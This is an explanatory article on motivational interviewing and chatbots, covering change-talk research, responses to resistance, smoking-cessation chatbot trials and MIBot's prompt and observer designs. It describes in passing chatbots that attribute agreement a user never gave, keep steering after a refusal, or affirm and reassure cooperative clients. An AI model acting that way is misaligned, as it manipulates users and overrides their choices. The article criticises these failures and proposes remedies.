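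| "You enjoy the parcels, and a lot of what's in them stays unworn. What was the last thing like that?" | Reflection of both sides, then open question asking for an example | "A green coat, in a sale. I was bored, and I already had two. I need to stop doing that." | Reason and need |
| "From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to feel less of that pull?" | Importance ruler | "About a 6." | A rating, neither change talk nor sustain talk |

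After her first answer, the chatbot could easily have made the mistake of replying, "Great reason! You'd also save money, sleep better and create less waste. Here are five tips for cutting down." This breaks the method because the chatbot gives her reasons instead of asking for her own. She may not care about waste, in which case she will agree politely or start to object. The tips also assume she has already decided, and the reply would have given her no chance to mention the unworn clothes.

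After she says 6, the conversation goes better if the chatbot asks why she didn't choose a lower number. If it asks, "Why only a 6? What stops it being a 9?", she might answer that she can afford the clothes and that shopping is harmless fun. The chatbot would then have prompted her to argue for the habit. The word "only" also suggests that she gave the wrong answer.

| Chatbot | Technique | Shopper | Kind of talk |
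|---|---|---|---|
| "Why a 6 and not a 3?" | Follow-up to the ruler | "I used to draw in the evenings, and I miss it. Last week I left my phone in the kitchen twice and drew instead." | Reason and taking steps |
| "You found your own way back to it, twice. When is the pull strongest? I can add something about that afterwards, if you'd like." | Affirmation, then asking before giving information | "When a sale alert comes up. If there isn't one, I can forget the app all evening. And yes, go on." | Ability, then permission |
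| "Your phone can silence one app's alerts and leave the others on. How does that fit with what you've noticed?" | Information, then asking what she makes of it | "It fits. I'm ready to try that." | Activation |
| "You want your evenings back, you miss drawing, and the unworn clothes bother you. You'd miss some of the parcels, too. Where does that leave you?" | Summary, then a question to see if she is ready to plan | "I'll switch the alerts off now, and the phone's staying in the kitchen on weeknights." | Commitment |

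The chatbot gave her one fact but no reasons to change. The drawing, which may be her strongest reason, came up only because the chatbot asked about a lower number, and no list of standard tips would have included it.

However, she asked for help to want the shopping less, and the conversation ended with a plan to change her behavior. The urge to shop may weaken once the alerts stop and she has something else to do in the evenings, but nothing in the conversation directly reduced it. The chatbot should later ask her whether she still feels the urge, as well as whether she kept to the plan.

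### Does technique change talk, and does talk change behaviour?

Researchers call the main account of how MI works the "technical hypothesis". *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI in veterinary practice, describes it as a chain in which the practitioner's technique evokes change talk, change talk strengthens commitment, and commitment predicts what the person does. The review also describes a complementary "relational hypothesis", in which the practitioner's empathy and respect for autonomy make people more open to change, whatever they say. It concludes that both mechanisms matter.

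*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested both hypotheses by pooling 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies dealt with alcohol or other drugs, and three-quarters of the samples were made up of people not seeking treatment. Raters had counted the counsellors' techniques and the clients' statements in recordings of the sessions. "MI-consistent" techniques include open questions, reflections and affirmations, while "MI-inconsistent" ones include confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice. The table gives the pooled correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

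| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MI-consistent techniques and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent techniques and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent techniques and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of techniques and change talk's share of client talk | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behaviour | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
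| Change talk's share of client talk and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |

The largest correlations are between counts, and they are the least informative. Longer sessions contain more of everything, so counts of techniques and statements rise together even if neither causes the other. Proportions avoid this problem, and their correlations are much smaller. Counsellors who stick more closely to MI get a slightly higher proportion of change talk, and clients with a higher proportion do slightly better afterwards. The number of reasons a person gives for changing doesn't predict how they do, but people who defend the habit more tend to do worse. Magill and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller 2014 review.

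The evidence that technique influences talk goes beyond these correlations. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* also describes 97 brief sessions about alcohol in an emergency department, where MI-consistent techniques were the only counsellor behaviours after which change talk was significantly more likely. There is also experimental evidence. Miller's 1993 trial randomly assigned drinkers to different counselling styles, and Moyers and colleagues later found that training counsellors to respond to client language, in addition to the relational skills, changed what clients said.

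The evidence that change talk influences behaviour is only correlational. A man who has already decided to stop drinking will probably say so, and he would probably have stopped even if nobody had asked. His change talk would predict his behaviour without causing it. Trials that randomly assign people to MI or to something else can show whether the whole conversation works, but not whether the change talk was responsible.

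Even if both links are causal, they are weak. Multiplying the two correlations for shares (0.11 and 0.16) gives about 0.02, a rough estimate of how much technique would affect behaviour by this route alone. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory describes. The estimate may be too low for chatbots, though, because their technique may vary much more than that of the counsellors in these studies. Those counsellors were trained and supervised, so their technique varied little, which limits how strongly it could correlate with anything.

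Results for reflections are no stronger. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients, many of them from MI studies. How often therapists reflected had almost no relationship with how well the sessions or the treatment went (a correlation of 0.02), and complex reflections did no better than simple ones. The correlations were slightly higher for reflections of change talk (0.12) and summaries (0.15), but neither was statistically significant. Elliott and colleagues did not measure how well the therapists reflected, and they argue that whether a reflection helps depends on its timing and accuracy. A therapist who reflects at the wrong moment, or carries on after the client has hesitated, raises the count without helping the client.

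These findings are a reason not to judge a chatbot by how much change talk it collects, because people's answers usually follow the framing of the question. In the schizophrenia study, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, patients replied to questions about not taking their medication with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. After questions that covered both sides, they gave change talk 36% of the time. A chatbot that keeps asking "Why would you want to change?" could therefore collect a lot of change talk from someone who is only being polite. The balance between change talk and sustain talk is a better measure, but it still predicts behaviour only weakly.

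### Why voicing reasons might work

The technical hypothesis does not explain why saying something should make a person more likely to do it. Miller and Gary Rose drew on two theories that give different answers. According to self-perception theory, the shopper hears herself say that she misses drawing and concludes that her evenings matter to her. According to dissonance theory, she notices that she values drawing but spends her evenings in an app, which makes her uncomfortable. She could relieve the discomfort by shopping less or by deciding that she was never much good at drawing, so dissonance does not guarantee the change the counsellor hopes for.

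If either theory is right, a chatbot should do most of what a counsellor does, because the person persuades herself by putting her reasons into words. Even a form with the same open questions should have some effect. Typing her own reasons should work better than choosing them from a menu. She would also need to feel that she chose her words freely, because if she thinks the chatbot led her into saying something, she has no reason to take it as evidence of what she wants.

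The pooled results only partly fit this account. If people persuade themselves by giving reasons for change, those who give more reasons should change more, but Magill and colleagues found no sign of that. The result for sustain talk fits better, since people who defend a habit may talk themselves into keeping it. But they may also just be expressing an intention they already had.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, focuses more on the kind of reason people have for acting than on how many reasons they have. *I Move*, which describes a web-based exercise programme built on this theory and MI, explains the distinction between autonomous and controlled motivation. People with autonomous motivation act because they enjoy something or value what it leads to, while those with controlled motivation act to gain a reward or to avoid punishment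 or guilt. The theory's proponents expect autonomous motivation to last longer and think it grows when people feel free to choose, able to succeed and understood by others.

According to self-determination theory, "I miss drawing" should lead to more lasting change than "My sister says I'm hopeless with money", even though both are change talk. The 2012 commentary *Motivational Interviewing* points out that MI puts more weight on how much change talk there is, how strong it is and when it comes than on this difference. A chatbot designed around the theory would check for guilt and outside pressure, and ask what the person herself cares about.

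A chatbot could also be readier to give advice. In MI the solutions should come from the client as far as possible, whereas in self-determination theory a person can freely adopt someone else's advice if she asked for it and may refuse it. The commentary mentions a study in which rural African American women watched a training video that included MI, and many thought the doctor asked too much and told the patient too little. If the shopper says "Just tell me what works", a chatbot that answers with another open question may seem evasive, and withholding the advice would respect her autonomy no more than giving it. Software may, however, be unable to give her the feeling that somebody understands her.

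According to the common-factors view, motivational interviewing (MI) works because it contains what all good therapy contains. Miller and Moyers reviewed 70 years of psychotherapy research and identified eight skills that distinguish more effective therapists, including accurate empathy, acceptance and the ability to inspire hope. MI had taught seven of them from the beginning, and the latest edition of the textbook added the eighth, genuineness. However, one of the eight is evocation, the part of MI its defenders consider distinctive, so the overlap does not show that evoking is unnecessary.

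Studies disagree about whether a counsellor's empathy predicts clients' results. Magill and colleagues found no relationship between empathy and later behaviour, but nearly all of their counsellors were empathic, averaging 4.3 out of 5, so there were few unempathic ones to compare them with. Earlier reviews of general psychotherapy, cited by Elliott and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' results, larger than the links between talk and behaviour in the MI studies. The trials in which listening alone eventually did as well as full MI also support the common-factors view, though in another trial listening alone did no better than a control condition.

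If common factors explain the results, a warm and attentive chatbot with no training in MI should do as well as one that follows MI closely. Both should fail with people who cannot believe that software understands them. Having the chatbot claim that it cares could do more harm than good if genuineness is one of those factors.

Chatbots could help researchers choose between these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to a version that asks evoking questions but never reflects, a version that listens warmly without steering, or a version that does both. It is hard to keep these versions separate with human counsellors, since even Carl Rogers seems to have favoured some kinds of statement without noticing. A language model may drift in the same way, but researchers can check every reply and correct its instructions. If the questions alone worked as well as the full method,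 that would support self-persuasion, and if the listening alone did, that would support common factors.

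## Responding when the person defends the habit

The shopper's first conversation went unusually smoothly. She defended her habit only once, when she mentioned the parcels, and many people defend theirs far more often.

### What "resistance" turned out to be

The textbook originally advised counsellors to "roll with resistance" by showing that they have understood an objection and letting the client go on from there, without arguing or dropping the subject. An older training module, *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style*, lists six replies that do this, three of which are reflections.

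The word "resistance" suited this advice badly because it suggested that the problem lay in the client. According to a summary of their 1995 article in *Motivational Interviewing*, Rollnick and Miller instead saw resistance as feedback on the counsellor's behaviour, and often as a sign that the counsellor had overestimated the client's readiness to change. In 2013 they divided resistance into sustain talk and discord, which is friction between client and counsellor. Great Lakes ATTC, an American training centre for addiction workers, calls discord a sign of "dissonance within the therapeutic relationship".

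A rough way to tell sustain talk from discord is to ask what the remark is about. "I love it when a parcel comes" is about shopping, so it is sustain talk. "You have no idea what my job is like" is about the counsellor, so it is discord. The counsellor should listen to sustain talk and respond to discord by doing something differently.

Sustain talk and discord can also produce each other. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), the US government's guide for addiction counsellors, warns that counsellors who mistake ambivalence for denial are likely to cause discord, and that discord often brings out more sustain talk. A counsellor who hears one objection after another should therefore review their own remarks.

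### Ways to reply

The simplest reply to sustain talk is a plain reflection, which gives the client nothing to argue with. An amplified reflection slightly overstates the objection, so that the client may correct it. AboutKidsHealth's *Techniques for Dancing with Discord*, a handout for clinicians, suggests starting one with a phrase such as "there is no way". A double-sided reflection states both halves of the ambivalence. Counsellors usually put the half that favours change last, because the client is likely to respond to what they heard most recently. An example in *Motivational Interviewing*, an open textbook chapter, starts with how shopping helps someone unwind and finishes with money. The handout suggests joining the halves with "yet", "and" or "but". "And" seems safest, since "but" can sound like the start of an argument.

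Reframing gives a fact a new interpretation. In the handout's example, a person has failed to change many times, and the counsellor presents this as continued commitment to a better life. In "agreement with a twist", the counsellor agrees first and then reframes. These replies suit sustain talk. For discord, the counsellor can apologise, say that the choice belongs to the client, or change the subject.

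Suppose the shopper comes back after a week. She kept her phone in the kitchen for three evenings and bought a pair of boots on the fourth.

| Shopper | Kind of talk | Chatbot | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought boots on Thursday. Honestly, it's the only fun I get after work." | Sustain talk | "After a day at work, shopping is what you look forward to." | Plain reflection: shows that the chatbot took in her point |
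| "Yes, and I can afford it. I don't see why it's a problem." | Sustain talk | "So the shopping doesn't cost you anything you'd miss." | Amplified reflection: overstates her point and leaves her to correct it |
| "Well, I didn't draw on Thursday. But it is fun." | Change talk, then sustain talk | "The shopping is fun, and on Thursday you didn't get to draw." | Double-sided reflection: keeps both halves and ends on her reason for change |
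| "I lasted three days and caved. It obviously doesn't work." | Sustain talk, about ability | "You had three evenings without it, and you know which one was hard." | Reframing: treats the same facts as progress |
| "Stop that. You turn everything I say into a reason to quit." | Discord | "You're right, and I'm sorry. We can talk about something else if you'd like." | Apology, then an offer to change the subject |
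| "I don't know. Maybe I don't even want to stop." | Unclear | "That's up to you. Do you want to keep talking about it, or leave it?" | Stresses her choice and asks what she wants |

The amplified reflection was the riskiest of these replies. It works only if the client disagrees with it, so the counsellor has to say something they expect to be wrong. It can pass as an honest guess when spoken in a neutral voice, but it may look sarcastic when typed. If the shopper had answered "Exactly", the chatbot would have led her to make a stronger case for the habit than she had intended. Chatbots can leave out amplified reflections with little loss.

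The reframing failed for another reason. It was fair on its own, because she had managed three evenings, but it was the third reply in a row in which the chatbot picked out something she said that supported the goal, and she noticed. The apology works only if the chatbot then stops. If it next asks about her drawing, she will reasonably conclude that the apology was another technique.

### Why arguing backfires

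Psychologists use reactance, as well as self-persuasion, to explain why arguments for change fail. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel that their freedom to do something is threatened become motivated to restore that freedom. They may do the thing, defend it or find that they want it more. A lecture meant to help someone want less could therefore strengthen the desire, even if the person follows the advice.

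The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the shopper talks herself into the habit by defending it, the chatbot should avoid prompting her to defend it. If she is protecting her freedom, telling her that the choice is hers should help even if she keeps defending the habit. In the schizophrenia study, such reminders seldom produced change talk, but they could still reduce reactance. The evidence on reactance is limited. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* cites a 2005 study by Karno and Longabaugh, in which clients prone to anger and reactance did poorly with clinicians who acted in ways inconsistent with MI.

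There is better evidence that a counsellor's style affects how much clients resist. In a 1985 study by Patterson and Forgatch, clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within the same session, and clients resisted more when the clinicians were directing.

The 1993 trial by Miller and colleagues gave drinkers a two-session check-up in which the counsellor kept to one style throughout. One group saw a counsellor who tried to persuade them to change and confronted their objections. Another saw a counsellor who listened reflectively and asked about their own concerns. Both groups had the check-up immediately, while a third group waited for it. The same counsellors used both styles, so differences between counsellors cannot explain the results.

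Clients who received the client-centred style voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those who received the other style. Clients who resisted more during the sessions were drinking more a year later. Across the trial, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year, and people who had the check-up immediately cut down more than those who waited. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking.

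The trial also found that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Writers on MI often quote this result, but it did not come from the random assignment, so it doesn't establish that confrontation led clients to drink more. Counsellors using the confrontational style challenged resistance when it arose, so they confronted resistant clients more often, and those clients may have been likely to drink more anyway. The trial does show that confrontation makes people defend their drinking. With only 42 people in three groups, it could easily have missed a moderate effect on the drinking itself.

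Moving to the next step before the person is ready may do harm, even without confrontation. In the drug treatment trial where MI had no effect, Miller's manual required therapists to give feedback and agree a plan within a single session. Paul Amrhein later analysed the recordings and found that commitment to abstinence rose steadily among the 72% of clients who did well. Among the rest, it dropped when the therapist presented the feedback and again when asked for a plan. Miller and Gary Rose think that these clients were not ready and that a good counsellor would have waited. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, but it is still a sensible warning for designers, because a scripted chatbot that always moves to the next step follows its manual even more rigidly than a therapist does.

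### The same chatbot with a different manner

People may react differently to a chatbot's arguments than to a counsellor's. Two experiments at Tilburg University in the Netherlands varied the style of a chatbot called Roby but not the medium.

He, Basar and colleagues (2022), in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, recruited 182 people and analysed results from 153 smokers, 78 of whom talked to a motivational interviewing chatbot and 75 to a neutral version. The motivational interviewing version reflected their answers, asked for their own reasons to quit and requested permission before giving information. To smokers with no intention of quitting, it replied, "That's okay if you are not ready. It's totally up to you". The neutral version said things like "Got it, let's move on" and listed common reasons to quit.

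The later experiment, reported in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024), compared MI with confrontation. The confrontational version of Roby expressed concern about people's smoking, challenged excuses such as smoking only socially, and gave unsolicited facts and advice. The researchers randomly assigned 287 smokers and analysed the 229 who finished, 112 of them in the MI group. Participants in both experiments had two short sessions on the same day, and the table gives their average final ratings out of 5.

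| Rating out of 5 | 2022: MI | 2022: neutral | 2024: MI | 2024: confrontational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely the chatbot resembled MI | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Engagement | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Working relationship | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 3.22 |
| Empathy | 3.46 | 3.35 | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction | Not measured | Not measured | 3.85 | 3.41 |

In the 2022 study, style made no significant difference to engagement, the working relationship or empathy. Motivation to quit rose from 6.1 to 6.7 on a ten-point ladder, about equally with both versions. Participants barely noticed the difference in style (first row), so this was a weak test of MI. The rise in motivation may also have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

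In the 2024 study, the smokers clearly preferred the MI version, but the main analysis found practically no difference between the groups in intention to quit or confidence that they could resist smoking. An exploratory analysis was more favorable to MI. Between the first and second sessions, intention rose from 5.7 to 6.3 in the MI group and from 5.7 to 5.9 in the confrontational group. Confidence rose only in the MI group, though it was still slightly higher in the confrontational group at the end.

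The MI chatbots received similar ratings in both years, while the confrontational one scored below the neutral one on every measure they shared. Perhaps confrontation spoiled the conversation more than MI improved it, although this compares two experiments that used different software. Even confrontation was fairly mild coming from a chatbot. One woman who talked to the confrontational version of Roby expected it to tell her that she had to quit, and was surprised when "it wasn't like that". He and colleagues suggest that the medium may make confrontation feel less harsh.

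Neither experiment measured smoking or tested MI on people with much of a habit to defend. The participants were mostly students who took part for course credit, smoked about five cigarettes a day and already had some wish to quit. In the 2024 experiment, 23% of the MI group and 18% of the confrontational group dropped out before the end. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the ratings leave out anyone who left because the chatbot annoyed them.

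*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers these experiments, gives different sample sizes, 172 and 287. The 287 is the number of participants assigned, not the number analysed, and the 172 matches neither the number recruited nor the number analysed in the original paper. The review also describes the 2024 participants as daily smokers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. According to the original paper, they came from university participant pools and had to have smoked at least once in the previous week.

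### Language models and reluctant clients

Both versions of Roby gave replies that people had written in advance. Language models compose their own, and researchers have begun to test how they respond when a client will not cooperate. *When Clients Stop Following* (June 2026) examines conversations between counselling models and simulated clients. When the client resisted, general-purpose models gave noticeably more psychoeducation (teaching people about their problem) and asked for more clarification. In MI terms, the teaching looks like the righting reflex. Models trained for counselling tended to affirm and reassure cooperative clients, and the paper argues that their training had included too few difficult clients.

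Instructions can change how a chatbot responds when someone defends a habit, so results from tests that include them are hard to apply to ordinary use. *Beyond Compliance* (April 2026) paired models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash with a simulated client built to resist. The researchers told every model to watch for resistance and respond by, for example, slowing down. A general-purpose assistant may have no such instruction when someone mentions their shopping to it.

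*Rolling With Resistance* (July 2026) reports that models trained to handle resistance gracefully can become more attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the session's goal. The paper concerns preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. To produce the better replies, the researchers asked a model to reflect the client's position and emphasise their autonomy without persuading, warning or moralising. The model could add at most one gentle question or double-sided reflection to keep the session's direction open.

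Giving up when the person defends the habit is a more serious failure if she chose the goal herself. A shopper who asked for help to want less doesn't get that help if the chatbot drops the subject the first time she praises a purchase. If a shop or a bank had chosen the goal, she would be better off with a chatbot that gave up easily. These studies used simulated clients, which have no habit to protect and can't get irritated and close the app, so they don't show how real people respond.

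### Ambivalence or refusal

A shopper who says "Maybe I don't even want to stop" may be arguing with herself, or she may be politely asking the chatbot to leave her alone. Motivational interviewing encourages the first reading. SAMHSA teaches that resistance "is an expression of ambivalence about change". This is kinder than calling it denial, but a client can't refuse if her counsellor treats every objection as ambivalence.

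Training slides from UMass Chan Medical School (2025) show how easily a reflection can attribute to a patient something they didn't say. A patient says they don't really want to be there, came because their daughter asked, and want to get it over with. One suggested reflection is "Her opinion matters to you, enough that you're willing to give it a try." The patient never expressed that willingness. Someone in a clinic may correct the clinician, but a tired person typing on a phone may let it pass, and the chatbot will then proceed as if they had agreed. Another example in the slides is better. A patient says "I don't like talking about this", and the clinician replies that the patient would like to focus on something else today.

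A shopper who gives reasons on both sides and keeps talking is probably ambivalent. If she says "I love the parcels, but I miss drawing," the chatbot can ask another question. If she says "I've thought about it, and I'm happy with how I shop," she has decided about the habit, and if she says "I don't want to talk about this," she is refusing the conversation. The chatbot should accept either answer without requiring her to persuade it that she is right.

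Typed words make the judgement harder. When Amrhein coded clients' speech, he also took account of signs such as a slight shrug, which made a promise less believable. A text chatbot never sees the shrug, so it should ask when it is unsure and follow simple rules about when to stop. The following rules are proposals, not the product of a trial:

1. If she refuses the subject, drop it in the next reply. Do not ask why or remind her of what she said earlier about drawing.
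2. If her meaning is unclear, ask once whether she wants to continue. Take anything short of a clear yes as a no.
3. If she gives up the goal, stop steering towards it. SAMHSA tells counsellors that "It is not a change goal until the client says so", and she should be able to unsay it. Offer a decisional balance only if she says she is undecided.
4. If discord returns after an apology, leave the subject for the rest of the conversation.
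5. After a refusal, wait for her to bring the subject up again. A new session or a scheduled reminder is not an invitation.
6. Keep helping with everything else, so that saying no costs her nothing.

MIBot, a chatbot that Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested with smokers in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, does something close to the second rule. A separate model checks for signs that either side is moving to end the conversation. If it finds one, the chatbot summarises the conversation and asks whether the person wants to continue. This is considerate towards someone who is winding down. But if she has just said "stop", the summary would repeat her own reasons for change one last time, so under the first rule the chatbot would leave it out.

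The rules will sometimes end a conversation that would have helped. With clothes shopping, that loss is small and worth accepting so that she can refuse. Miller would steer a drunk driver toward change because other people could die, and a chatbot talking to a drunk driver should state the danger plainly even if he has asked it to drop the subject. It should not present the warning as a reflection of his own views.

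The shopper can also decide in advance how persistent the chatbot should be. She knows her own excuses, and might tell it on a calm Sunday, "If I say I can afford it, ask me about the drawing." The chatbot would then have her permission to ask on Thursday evening, when she would rather not hear the question. She must still be able to withdraw that permission on Thursday, and the chatbot should accept her first request to stop.

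## Building a chatbot that can hold the conversation

Developers of a motivational interviewing chatbot first have to decide how much of the conversation to write in advance. In a fully scripted chatbot, people write every reply. In a hybrid, people write the questions and a language model adds reflections between them. In a fully generative chatbot, a language model writes everything, guided by a prompt, which is a set of written instructions the model receives along with the conversation.

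Engineers at the University of Toronto and clinicians at the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health have built all three kinds for smokers. Their MIBot project began in 2018, and its successive versions show what each design can do.

### Scripts, hybrids and fully generative chatbots

The group's first chatbot, Smokefreed, was fully scripted. Software classified what the smoker typed and picked a reply from a fixed set of questions and reflections. Clinicians can read every sentence of a script before a client does, but the writers have to foresee what clients will say. If the shopper says that boots are the only fun she gets after work, a script may have a reply about enjoyment, but it won't have one about the drawing she mentioned last week.

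Some scripts also restrict what the client can say. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) compares three text-based exercise coaches: a script with clickable answers, a person who had recently trained in MI, and Aimi, a chatbot built on a language model. Eighteen volunteers pretended to be inactive and had a session with each. They liked the script's speed, but some felt restricted. One said the set answers made it feel "like the coach was assuming how I felt". Set answers are a serious fault in MI, because a person who clicks on a ready-made reason has not put her own into words.

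MIBot 5.2, which the Toronto group tested in November 2022, asked five scripted questions and used a language model to write reflections on the client's answers. Some answers also led to scripted follow-up questions. This design limits the damage a language model can do, since a poor reflection takes up only one turn before the next question brings the conversation back to the script. But the script can also leave a good answer unexplored. If the shopper brings up her drawing, the model can reflect it, but the script then moves on.

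Version 6.3A, tested two years later, has no script. Smokers rated its empathy at 42 out of 50 on average, compared with 36 for version 5.2. Ali and colleagues report that the largest improvement was in showing care and compassion. Different smokers rated each version, and the later version used a newer model, so the lack of a script may not account for the whole difference.

Developers can also combine the designs. For the shopper, it would make sense to script the sentences whose exact wording matters, such as the statement of who runs the service, the request for permission and the reply to a refusal. A language model could write the reflections, which nobody can prepare in advance.

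### One prompt and five corrections

Version 6.3A runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot* (Mahmood, 2025) explains that the group started with a single prompt because it was the simplest design and they wanted to see how well it worked before adding anything. The first prompt, three lines long, told the model to act as a skilled MI counsellor, help smokers resolve their ambivalence, and greet the client by name. Everything else depended on the knowledge of MI from GPT-4o's training.

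The group tested each prompt on researchers who played smokers and on a second copy of GPT-4o given a smoker's life story. One of these simulated smokers worked 60 hours a week, had just missed a promotion and was tired of hearing about quitting from his wife and doctor. Engineers and MI clinicians read the transcripts together and revised the prompt to correct five main faults.

| Fault | What the chatbot did | What the final prompt tells it |
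|---|---|---|
| Length | Wrote long paragraphs that could overwhelm the client | "Keep your responses short. Do not talk more than your client." |
| Language | Used terms that some clients might not know | Avoid complex terminology and adapt to the client's background |
| Assumptions | Guessed how much the client smoked | "You don't know anything about the client's nicotine use yet." |
| Haste | Raised smoking before building any rapport | Start with friendly conversation and lead gradually to smoking |
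| Planning too early | Moved to practical steps before the client was ready | Keep the pace slow and look for signs of readiness first |

The fifth correction is the longest in the prompt. The signs of readiness include more change talk, less sustain talk and questions about what happens next. When these appear, the model should ask whether the client wants to talk about anything else, summarise the conversation and ask permission to discuss a plan. If the client hesitates, it should go back to evoking. The therapists in Miller's drug treatment trial could not do this, because their manual required a plan within the session.

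A chatbot that has about 20 minutes and is told not to rush into planning may never reach a plan. Ali (2025), in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, reports that another program told the chatbot to wrap up when a conversation ran long, because the study paid people for a fixed amount of time, and that this cut some conversations short. Of the ten questions in the empathy survey, smokers gave version 6.3A its lowest rating for making a plan of action with them. But version 5.2 also did badly on this question, so the prompt is not the only possible cause.

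The group stopped revising when its members were informally satisfied. The table records what experienced clinicians noticed, but the group did not compare prompts with and without each instruction, so nobody knows how much each correction helped. Most of the corrections would suit the shopper too. Her chatbot should not assume that she shops every evening or that she is in debt.

### Three observers

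A language model can fail to follow its instructions, so the Toronto group added three "observers" to check the conversation as it happens. Each is a separate copy of GPT-4o with its own prompt and one question to answer.

The moderator checks each reply, together with the most recent exchanges, before the client sees it. If it flags the reply as encouraging the client to keep smoking or to hurt themselves, the counsellor model writes another, up to five times. In the study, an acceptable reply always came within four attempts. The group wanted the moderator to be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a rewrite.

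The off-track classifier detects whether the client is deliberately steering the conversation away from smoking, for example by demanding outlandish replies. The group tuned it to give clients the benefit of the doubt, and instructed it in the prompt not to count disagreement with the counsellor as going off track. In the study, the researchers used it to identify paid participants who were not taking part seriously, so that they could exclude them. In ordinary use, it could end the conversation.

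The end classifier, described earlier, triggers a closing summary. Its prompt distinguishes ending a subject from ending the conversation, and instructs it to answer yes only when the conversation is definitely ending.

None of the three would handle the shopper's refusal. If she says "I don't want to talk about this", the off-track classifier should treat it as legitimate, and the end classifier should treat it as a change of subject. The moderator checks only the chatbot's replies, and an oversensitive one might block the right reply. It could classify "That's fine, we'll leave your shopping as it is" as encouragement to keep shopping. A chatbot for her would need a fourth observer that detects refusals and stops the steering, and a moderator that allows replies accepting a refusal.

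### Choosing a technique before writing the reply

In version 6.3A, the model decides what kind of reply to give and writes it in one step. Some developers split this into two steps, on the theory that a model will follow MI more reliably if it first has to choose a technique.

The Toronto group tried this in version 6.3B. A "selector" model summarises the client's last message and the progress so far, looks for change talk and sustain talk, and checks whether the client has given permission for advice. It then picks one of 14 techniques, such as an open question, a complex reflection or a summary. A second model receives the prompt from version 6.3A plus an instruction to use the chosen technique. Ninety-three smokers talked to this version shortly after 106 others had talked to version 6.3A.

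| Average result | One step (6.3A) | Two steps (6.3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy rating out of 50 | 42 | 36 |
| Reflections per question | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Change talk as a share of change talk and sustain talk | 68% | 64% |
| Rise in confidence about quitting after a week, on a 0 to 10 scale | 1.66 | 1.73 |

The two-step version gave more reflections per question, which brought its ratio into the recommended range of one to two. This gain is uncertain because Ali scored both versions with a newer automated system, whereas the original paper had given version 6.3A a ratio of 1.3, already within the range. The differences in change talk and confidence are too small to matter.

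The loss of empathy is the clearest result. Smokers rated version 6.3B no higher overall than the old hybrid, and lower on putting them at ease, letting them tell their story and really listening. The researchers did not randomly assign smokers to the versions, but they recruited the two groups within a few weeks of each other, and both versions used GPT-4o. Ali suggests that the second model has to use the chosen technique even when another reply would be more natural.

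The list of options may be part of the problem, because it has no entry for plain sympathy. If the shopper says she bought the boots on the day her mother went into hospital, a friend would say "I'm sorry, how is she?" But the selector has to choose a reflection, an affirmation, a question or another listed option, and the second model then has to write a reply of that type.

Aimi divides the work further. At each turn, one step checks whether the conversation has met the goals of its current stage and can move to the next. The stages are engaging, focusing, evoking and planning, in that order. A second step plans a reply using techniques suited to the stage, and a third writes it. Other checks detect off-topic messages and clients who change their goal during planning. If the goal changes, the conversation returns to evoking. Aimi runs on Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model from Meta, partly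 because each step adds to the reply time. It typically replied in about five seconds, compared with 38 for the human coach, and several volunteers lost patience waiting for the coach.

An expert scored Aimi's technique about as highly as the novice coach's, and volunteers' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly. Aimi's developers suggest that checking each stage kept the chatbot from planning too soon and helped it draw out change talk. They cannot confirm this from their study, which did not include a single-prompt version of Aimi. The volunteers were also acting, and two-thirds of them already got the recommended amount of exercise, which would have made it easy for them to give reasons to exercise.

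*CAMI* (2025) describes a chatbot that first infers the client's state. It then looks for a topic that might produce change talk, chooses an MI technique and writes the reply. It finds topics in a tree of possible motivations, arranged from general to specific, which its developers built from recorded MI conversations and Wikipedia. They report that it did better than other counselling chatbots in automated and expert evaluations.

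The tree could help when a client has run out of things to say, but it also gives the chatbot other people's reasons to offer, whereas MI depends on the client's own.

So far there is little evidence that separating the steps improves the conversation, and some evidence that clients like it less. But separation does record which technique the chatbot chose. If the chatbot keeps giving information to people who are defending their habit, its developers can see whether it chose the wrong technique or carried out the right one badly. A sensible start for the shopper's chatbot would be one good prompt, with separate checks for the few mistakes it must not make, such as ignoring a refusal.

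### How language models go wrong

Unlike a script, which has only the mistakes its writers put into it, a language model can make new ones in every conversation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are now old, and newer models may make some of the following mistakes less often. Developers will have to check, because most of these mistakes come from habits that are useful in other conversations, such as giving full answers and being agreeable.

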